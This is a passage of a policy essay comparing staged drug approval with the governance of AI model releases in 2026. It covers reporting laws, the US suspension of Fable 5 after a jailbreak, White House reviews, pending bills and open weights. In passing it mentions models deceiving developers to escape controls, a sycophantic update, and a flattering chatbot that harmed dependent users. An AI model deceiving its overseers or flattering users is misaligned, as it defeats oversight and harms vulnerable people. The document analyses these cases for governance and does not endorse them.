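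The emphasis on starting trials early has some support. In Tibau and colleagues' data, drugs whose confirmatory trial was already running at the time of approval converted to regular approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. But companies may start trials early for the drugs they have the most confidence in, so the rule might not halve the wait for other drugs.

Congress also made withdrawal quicker. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, shows why. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, but in 2019 a confirmatory trial in about 1,700 women found no benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the maker asked for a hearing, which took place in 2022. Women could still get the drug until it lost its approval in April 2023, more than three years after the trial failed. Under the new procedure, the maker gets notice, an explanation,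 a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The public can comment, and the maker can ask for an advisory committee if none has already considered the matter.

A regulator can also narrow a licence. Gefitinib, a lung cancer drug, received accelerated approval in 2003, but a later trial found that it did not extend survival in patients generally. In 2005 the FDA restricted it to people who were already benefiting from it. Researchers found that it acts mainly on tumours with certain mutations, and in 2015 the agency approved it for patients with those tumours. Ivacaftor's licence was only ever expanded, so gefitinib is better evidence that a regulator can narrow an indication and later replace it with a more accurate one.

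### What AI developers must report

AI developers have had reporting duties for less time than drug companies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines for those reports.

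| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Largely the same companies | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What | Catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, some deception by a model | Similar incidents | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, serious security breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure |
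| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

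Under the European code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act's reporting duty still applies to any Meta model that falls into the category.

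The rules on monitoring are looser. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Signatories of the European code agree to monitor their models after release and give independent evaluators access. They also update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, somewhat as drug makers file periodic reports.

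None of these duties works like the conditions on an early drug licence. A developer that fails to report in California or New York risks a fine but keeps its right to offer the model. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Even under EU rules, though, a developer doesn't have to show good results from one group of users before admitting the next.

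California's threshold is also very high by medical standards. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If drug makers had to report only disasters on that scale, the FDA would not have heard about the three brain infections that exposed the danger of natalizumab. OpenAI's sycophantic update would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold as well. The law does cover one kind of near miss. Even if nobody gets hurt, a developer must report a model that, outside a test, deceives the developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a higher risk of catastrophe.

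Copying the medical definition would not work either. If three in every 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users die in a year, that is 3.6 million deaths, nearly all unrelated to the product. A useful rule would have to name particular events, such as a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot about suicide, or an overdose that matches a chatbot's advice. It could also require regular counts of less serious failures.

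### Counting and tracing harms

Drug regulators get by with poor data. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Regulators usually don't know exactly how many people took the drug, either. They can still learn something by comparing the reports with one another. If a of the A reports about one drug mention a particular reaction, and b of the B reports about all other drugs do, the proportional reporting ratio is

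(a / A) / (b / B)

Suppose 20 of 400 reports about a new drug mention liver failure (5%), compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs (1%). The ratio is 5, which would be a reason to investigate, but not proof that the drug causes liver failure. The method still works when reports are missing, as long as doctors fail to report at about the same rate for every drug and reaction. Reports must also describe reactions in the same terms, and regulators have a standard medical dictionary for that.

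AI has no dictionary of harms that is as widely used. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations working with AI don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Tracing a single harm to a model is harder still. A patient knows which pill they took, and a doctor can often stop the drug to see whether the symptoms go away. The victim of a cyberattack sees only the damage, and the attacker, who may have used several models or none, has good reason to hide it. Even if investigators find the conversation, they have to ask whether the attacker could have done the same with a search engine or a weaker model. Harm from bad advice is also hard to attribute, because the person chose to follow the advice and may have heard the same thing from a friend.

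Developers of hosted models, though, have a record that drug regulators lack of exactly what each user received and when. Because they know the total number of answers, they can calculate a failure rate without waiting for patients to complain. If a model answers two million questions about doses and recommends a dangerous amount in 300 of the answers, the failure rate is about 1 in 6,700. A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can also search its records for everyone who has already used it.

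How far back a developer can search depends on how long it keeps its records. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it hold their data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If Anthropic discovered a jailbreak 45 days after someone first used it, the records from the first 15 days would be gone. Records kept for a month would not help with a harm like rofecoxib's, which took a year and a half to appear. Keeping every conversation for years would create a privacy risk, but developers could keep counts and suspicious cases for longer and delete the rest.

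Usage logs also don't record what users do after a conversation. To learn whether anyone took a dangerous dose that a model recommended, researchers would have to link consenting users' logs to their medical records, as drug researchers link prescriptions to hospital admissions.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government had two AI models withdrawn within hours. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its vetted partners on 9 June. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known about the release in advance and had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

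Two days later, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and then the Treasury secretary that his researchers had got past those safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the country, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 pm, though the company's older models stayed available.

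The two sides give different accounts of that Friday. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat.

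They also disagree about what the jailbreak meant. Anthropic called it narrow, pointed out that other public models could find the same flaws, and argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt all new frontier releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

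That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that the same centre considered even the original safeguards extremely strong. Officials may have been worried about more than the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it added about 50 organisations to the list of Mythos partners they had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

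The models returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. The model with fewer safeguards returned first, which makes sense if the government trusted those users more than it trusted any classifier. At that point, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

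The return had conditions. According to Spencer Fane, the Commerce secretary's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to tell it about malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, and set up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. This comes closer than any of the reporting laws to making continued access depend on later duties. But it binds only one company, and the commitments are vague compared with a confirmatory study that has a target date.

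American drug law also lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug is an imminent hazard, and the maker then gets a rapid hearing. Joseph Califano did this in 1977 with phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid, but he still allowed 90 days for doctors to move patients to other treatments. Anthropic had only hours to comply with an order that gave no specific reasons, and no hearing was scheduled. The company says it supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

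Whether the suspension made anyone safer depends on whose account is right. If weaker models could already do everything the technique made possible, the public lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks and got it back with more false alarms. If the technique would have led attackers to something worse, the suspension was well worth three weeks without the model. Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing the model, or what would justify restoring it. A staged permission could set both conditions before release, as a drug maker and the FDA settle the terms of a confirmatory study before approval.

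### When users depend on a model

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few people can have come to rely on it, but its removal still caused trouble. Axios reported uncertainty in the industry and among allied countries that had lost some of their ability to defend against cyberattacks. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If the order had come a year later, with the model built into hospital software and bank security, it would have been far more disruptive.

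People also become attached to models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when about 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. The users most upset at losing a flattering chatbot may be the ones it was harming, much as a patient dependent on a sedative may suffer most when a doctor stops it suddenly.

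When users depend on a model, withdrawing it can harm them too, which affects when withdrawal is worthwhile. Suppose a fault in a model seriously harms one user in 100,000 each month, while sudden withdrawal would cause a one-time serious harm to one user in 20,000 through cancelled appointments and broken security systems. Withdrawal then reduces total harm only if the fault would otherwise last more than five months. If an older model can take over and prevent nine-tenths of the disruption, that threshold falls to about two weeks. A fallback therefore makes the regulator's threat to withdraw a model more believable, and developers will take their other duties more seriously if they believe it.

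A permission could require the developer to keep the previous version running for some months after each release, and require deployers in hospitals or power companies to practise switching to it. Regulators could also copy the FDA's treatment of gefitinib by closing a model to new users while letting existing users continue. That suits a tool with a modest error rate, but would be a poor response to a model that helps people carry out attacks, because the attackers may already have accounts. In those cases, the developer can block the harmful ability and leave the rest, if its classifiers can distinguish requests for that ability from other requests.

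### Open weights cannot be recalled

All of this assumes that the developer controls the model. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of a language model called LLaMA to researchers it had vetted, as a staged permission would require. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it had permanently lost the ability to limit who could use the model.

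When a developer deliberately publishes weights, the regulator can no longer narrow or end the permission. Some duties can survive, because the developer can still warn users about a fault and release a corrected version, and companies that host open models can stop offering the old one. But the people a regulator most wants to stop are the least likely to update. The developer also has no logs of what people do with copies on their own computers, so it may never learn of a problem it should report.

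The June order had this limitation too. According to Anthropic, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that could reproduce the demonstration in Amazon's report. The Chinese company behind it had published the weights of earlier models in the series, and no letter to Anthropic could affect copies of those weights.

Gene therapy is a partial medical counterpart to releasing open model weights. Doctors can't remove a new gene from a patient, so the FDA recommends following some recipients for up to 15 years. But if a danger appears, the agency can stop new patients from getting the treatment, whereas open weights can keep reaching new people even after everyone agrees that publishing them was a mistake.

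Once a model's weights are public, no later stage can correct an early mistake, so the evidence must meet the final stage's standard before release. Testers should assume that someone will remove the safeguards and train the model further, and should measure what it can do after those changes. A developer could also offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights after a year or so, once it knows more about the model's faults. In that time the developer would learn more about ordinary mistakes than about deliberate misuse, because hosted users cannot alter the model.

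The same permanence protects users, because nobody can switch off an open model overnight, whether over a real danger, a commercial decision or a quarrel with a government. After June, a hospital in Canada or a bank in South Korea had a good reason to want an open model as a backup. If a model adds little to what attackers can already do, this protection may matter more than being able to recall it.

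## Who grants permission, and with what authority

The US government stopped Fable 5 with an export control order because no law made it the licensing authority for AI models. Drug regulators have legal authority to license drugs, and much of what they get from companies depends on it.

### What the power to refuse does

In most countries a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. If the company submits weak evidence, or none, the drug stays off the market, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it's dangerous. An authority that can only remove products has a harder job, because it has to notice a danger and make a case against the product while people are already using it.

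As Carpenter and Ezell note, the need for approval makes companies run the tests a regulator wants. It also makes them share their data. The FDA expects results for each patient, so its own staff can redo the company's analysis.

Suppose a developer expects to earn $20 million a day from a new model, and a useful safety test costs $5 million. If the worst penalty for skipping the test is California's $1 million fine, the developer would earn the fine back in 72 minutes. If a regulator can refuse permission until it sees the result, each day of waiting for the test costs the developer $20 million, so the developer will probably have the result ready before it applies. Reputation and lawsuits matter too, but only if someone finds the harm and traces it to the model.

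Refusing approval is less useful for enforcing what a company promises to do afterward. Once the company has full access to the market, the regulator can only threaten to withdraw the product, and withdrawal is slow and unpopular. Staging helps because the regulator still has something to refuse. If a model would earn $100 million from its first group of users and another $900 million from everyone else, the regulator can hold back the wider release, and the $900 million with it, when a promised study is late.

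### When the developer runs the stages

Most staged releases in 2026 had no such authority behind them. Anthropic designed Project Glasswing, chose its members, set the condition for general release and decided when its own safeguards met that condition. OpenAI did much the same with its programmes.

Letting the developer design the stages has advantages, because the developer knows the model best and can move quickly. Anthropic started Glasswing in April, more than three months before members of the House introduced their first version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills now before Congress. If the government had insisted on designing the stages itself, it might have had nothing ready.

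The developer earns more each time it widens access. This can affect even an honest developer's judgement, since people who have spent months building a safeguard may sincerely overrate it. A developer that waits for another month of evidence may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Nobody outside the company can hold it to its plan. A drug maker has to ask the regulator before it drops a study from its licence conditions, whereas a developer can revise its own conditions whenever they become inconvenient.

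### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

The Trump administration began by removing rules. Within days of returning to office in January 2025, it revoked the previous administration's order requiring developers to share safety test results. In December 2025 it moved against state AI laws.

Mythos Preview changed the discussion. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order that would require future models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*). The White House chief of staff soon played this down.

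*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the White House pulled an executive order just before President Trump was due to sign it in front of technology executives on 21 May. The industry had objected, and senior advisers had doubts. The draft had proposed 90 days of voluntary government access to models. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

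The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

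In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The government would therefore get a model first, then selected defenders, and presumably the public after that. This looks like the beginning of a staged permission, but the order contains no test for moving from the partners to the public. It also covers only hacking, so a model dangerous in biology but poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it.

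Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order can be read as authorising a mandatory licence or preclearance. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government (section 5(c)).

CSIS expected the order to change little in practice. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release. But within weeks, officials had gone well beyond examining models.

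### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the Trump administration's request. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it. OpenAI didn't name them. The company said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking and did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, but conceded that other tools might make the model more dangerous.

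OpenAI complied but objected to the process becoming a long-term default, and called the restriction a temporary step towards wider availability within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of the FRONTIER Act, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

By 17 July the restriction was over. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) counted GPT-5.6 among the models that the government had evaluated, kept off the market and then let back on, and said nobody knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. GPT-5.6 went from a narrow group of users to a broad one in about three weeks, as a medicine might under a very fast adaptive licence, but there was no public threshold for it to pass.

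In the same week, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that the White House was taking over the choice of early users, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. One said that Gold Eagle, a new government programme for finding and fixing software flaws, would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. One also said that future releases would need explicit approval for each partner. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, and that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

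The official's description is legally accurate, since the June order gives nobody the power to approve a release, but it is hard to reconcile with what the companies experienced. Two weeks before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the Commerce Department had shown that it could act against a developer whose release it objected to.

### The unpublished framework

The framework met its 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On 4 August officials went through it privately with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

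*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) later reported that the review would not cover open models. Officials told the companies that this exemption held for the time being, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. No single department was in charge. Five Democratic senators had written to ask what criteria the government used to evaluate models and what had justified its action against Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described the result as a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

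The administration then added another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force began 120 days of work in October and told developers to report incidents.

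On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals in a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that board reviews and control standards are due in January at six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Public deadlines are better than a secret framework because outsiders can see when a company misses one. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord gives nobody the power to hold back a model if the auditor finds a serious fault.

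### How the review compares with a drug licence

The events of 2026 broadly resembled adaptive licensing. A small group got a model first, more people got it later, and the government could restrict it again. The two differ in the rules for those steps.

| | Early licence for a medicine | US review of frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published in law, such as the EU's four conditions for a conditional licence | A classified threshold and an unpublished framework |
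| Evidence plan | Named studies with deadlines, binding on the maker | None in public, apart from broad commitments by Anthropic |
| Reasons | The EMA publishes its assessment, including when it refuses | No published assessment for Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 |
| Appeal | The maker can ask for a re-examination in the EU, or a hearing and then a court in the US | Private negotiation |
| Widening | The regulator compares new results with the plan | Officials agree to it |

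Some of the secrecy is defensible. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses interest the National Security Agency. But the government could still disclose which abilities it measures, what kind of result leads to a restriction and how long a review takes, without revealing the test questions.

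An appeal would also have been useful in June. The dispute was over whether one jailbreak gave attackers anything new, a fairly technical question that an independent panel could have examined within days. American export control law exempts most such orders from the usual court review, so the company's practical choice was to negotiate.

Londoño argues that the White House's informal system is worse than a formal licence, because a drug regulator must at least tie its decisions to specific risks, follow a procedure set by Congress, and give reasons that companies and scientists can challenge. Under the White House's approach, a developer that declines a voluntary test has to wonder which unrelated law officials might use against it. Londoño calls this "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it invites political favouritism. His criticism carries some weight because he works for the Cato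 Institute, a libertarian think tank that dislikes the FDA's methods and opposes copying them for AI.

Much of this is persuasive, though there is no proof that officials favoured or punished anyone for political reasons. The government says it acted on its own evaluation of the risks, but nobody outside the government can check this. If officials had a good reason, publishing it would have protected them as well as Anthropic.

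### Making the review binding

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) considers the same order but argues that the government should keep the review and make it compulsory. A voluntary system reaches developers that are willing to cooperate, but it does nothing about one that is reckless, answers to a hostile government or later stops cooperating.

The article concedes that AI systems are less fixed than drugs and that many tests of harm are unreliable, but it makes an exception for hacking. A software flaw either exists or doesn't, and the model either exploits it or fails, so a regulator can base a threshold on the result. On this view, the June order has already solved the technical problem, and only a political choice remains.

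A regulator setting a threshold has to measure what a model adds to existing tools. In June, nobody disputed that Fable 5 had written an exploit, only whether that mattered if weaker models could do the same. The regulator could require, for example, that a model not enable amateurs to break into a test network that they can't break into with last year's public models. But the comparison changes every few months as the tools improve, so someone would have to keep rebuilding the network and repeating the test.

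The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a release gate can be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. In May the centre had about 30 people and had done 40 evaluations, according to Federal News Network. It had received $30 million since 2024, less than similar bodies in Canada and Singapore. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, wanted $50–100 million a year for it, and the Federation of American Scientists proposed up to $155 million a year plus the cost of setting up secure computing facilities.

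Staging adds to the workload. If five developers each release five major versions a year and every review takes 30 days, CAISI would have about two reviews under way at any time. If each version had to pass three gates, there would be about six, with at most five people on each. A regulator could reduce this by allowing minor updates under a plan agreed in advance, but it would still need several times its present staff. Otherwise it would have to approve models without proper review or delay their release.

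Governments can also leave testing to private assessors, as several of the bills in Congress would. These assessors can pay higher salaries and expand sooner than a government agency. But an assessor with only a handful of customers risks losing much of its revenue if it fails one customer's model. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five leading developers, having the government test models might be faster and more independent than building a new private industry.

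### Delay, incumbents and capture

The first argument against pre-approval is that it delays products that would have helped people. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett, gives the example of the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It also quotes a figure of 10 to 15 years for a drug to get from discovery to registration, whereas many AI models last only 10 to 15 months.

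The comparison of times exaggerates the problem because most of those 10 to 15 years go on research and trials. The FDA aims to review a standard application in about ten months. That would still be far too slow for AI, but nobody in Washington has proposed a review that long. A 30-day review would take up about a twelfth of the life of a model that lasts a year, and less if it overlaps with the developer's own tests.

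Propranolol is a more troubling example of staging because it got a narrow approval fairly early but waited a long time for a wider one. Staged AI permissions could stall in the same way if the regulator is comfortable with the first group and sees no urgency about the second. American doctors could prescribe propranolol off-label in the meantime, but users can't get around a slow regulator if a classifier enforces the limits on an AI model. Deadlines would help, such as a rule that the regulator must either widen access within a set time or publish its reasons for refusing.

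Pre-approval may also favour large companies. If the evidence for one model costs $10 million, that is 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Out of Control argues that big firms can hire lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't.

There are ways to reduce the burden on small developers. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The original FRONTIER Act varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most start-ups build products on other companies' models, so they would need no permission of their own unless their use was restricted. A narrow first stage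 could help a small developer, who could apply with less evidence than general release requires. Small biotechnology companies use early licences for rare diseases in this way. But a vetted stage brings in little money, and a start-up may run out before it qualifies for the next stage.

The same essay objects that an approval process for a tool that produces speech may be unconstitutional in the United States, where courts are very reluctant to let the government block speech in advance. A permission that depends on whether a model can break into computers would be easier to defend than one that depends on what it says about politics.

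Companies can also influence how the rules are written. CSIS read the June order's delay and softer wording as further evidence that technology executives have extraordinary influence over the White House. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The bill would arguably have made stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and passing a weak law might also have left Congress unwilling to pass a stronger one.

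Companies tend to prefer rules that suit their business. According to 高, OpenAI wanted one federal standard in place of differing state laws. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early limits on open models. Anthropic said it supported compulsory testing and a government power to block models. It opposed overriding state laws unless the federal replacement was as strong. Its October draft is all the more surprising given these views. Companies may sincerely hold positions that also benefit them. A licensing authority will need their technical advice, so it should at least publish what they ask for.

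### The proposals open in December 2026

A plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and three bills would change who grants permission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, but a Senate draft from September would (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

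Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, comes closest to a drug licence because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the administration's current approach official.

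The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

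Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

| Proposal | Who tests | Main power | Graduated, or yes or no? |
|---|---|---|---|
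| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers | Blocking a dangerous model | Yes or no |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Refusing approval before release | Yes or no |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Blocking release, and limiting how fast capabilities grow | Partly graduated: testing before internal use and before release |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Blocking risky training | Partly graduated: a wait before a model helps build its successor |

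The graduated parts of the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan cover how developers build and use models internally. Neither sets out how access would widen from hospitals to the general public, or from vetted security firms to everyone else. Amodei's wait resembles an American rule that a company must submit its plans for human trials of a new drug to the FDA and wait 30 days, after which it may begin unless the agency objects. Amodei's wait gives evaluators time to use the power to block, but a fixed wait alone would end whether or not anyone had learned anything.

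A regulator that can only approve or refuse general release will refuse some models that should have a limited release and approve others that should start with one. Suppose general release of a model would do 100 units of good and 120 of harm, while release to vetted users would do 40 of good and 5 of harm. The regulator has to refuse, and people lose a net benefit of 35. If general release would do only 80 units of harm, the regulator would approve it for a net gain of 20, although starting with vetted users would have gained 35 and given the regulator evidence for its next decision.

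Congress could fix this with a fairly small addition, letting a regulator that may refuse permission also grant it for named users and uses, with review dates and a list of the evidence it expects. Congress had to make a similar change to drug law. The FDA could refuse drugs for decades before Congress clearly empowered it in 2007 to require the restricted safety programmes it now uses for the riskiest ones. Without an explicit power, a regulator might still attach conditions informally, but a developer could challenge them in court or ignore them.

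Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The Commerce secretary, however, would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. For the first year and a half, then, the government would have legal authority to stop a model but no regular way to release one in stages.

### The limits of one country's licence

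National drug licensing works fairly well because a drug mostly harms the people who take it. If the FDA refuses a drug that Brazil approves, Americans are largely protected. The same is true of an AI model that gives bad medical advice. But a criminal abroad can attack an American hospital with a model that no American regulator has seen.

Foreign rivals make this more pressing. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat American models on at least one independent test, according to CNBC. David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, warned that the rest of the world wouldn't play by American rules. He has a point about attackers, who will use whatever models they can get. But the rules can still help, because a review can catch faults in the models that most Americans use and give defenders a short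 head start.

The exemption for open models leaves a larger gap. Under the White House's framework, a developer can publish a model's weights, which nobody can then recall, without first providing any evidence. The exemption has some justification, since a voluntary American review can't compel a Chinese developer, and a burden on American open models alone could push their users towards Chinese ones. But because it depends on how a developer distributes a model, whatever the model can do, it lets the most dangerous kind of release avoid review.

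American decisions also affect people who have no say in them. Allied governments had no part in the June order that cut off their citizens. Medicines rarely cause this problem because each country licenses them for itself. Smaller regulators often rely on the assessments of larger ones but make their own decisions, which they can do because the FDA and the EMA publish so much of their reasoning. Allies can't rely on an American review in this way if it is secret.

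Countries are closer to agreeing on what safety documents developers should publish than on how to license deployment. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers of frontier models should adopt and publish safety frameworks, though international meetings have shifted their focus from safety towards investment and adoption. Governments that can't agree on a common licence could still agree on tests. If the United States, Britain and the EU accepted one another's test results, a developer would have to show only once how easily its safeguards fail, and each government could still decide who gets the model first.
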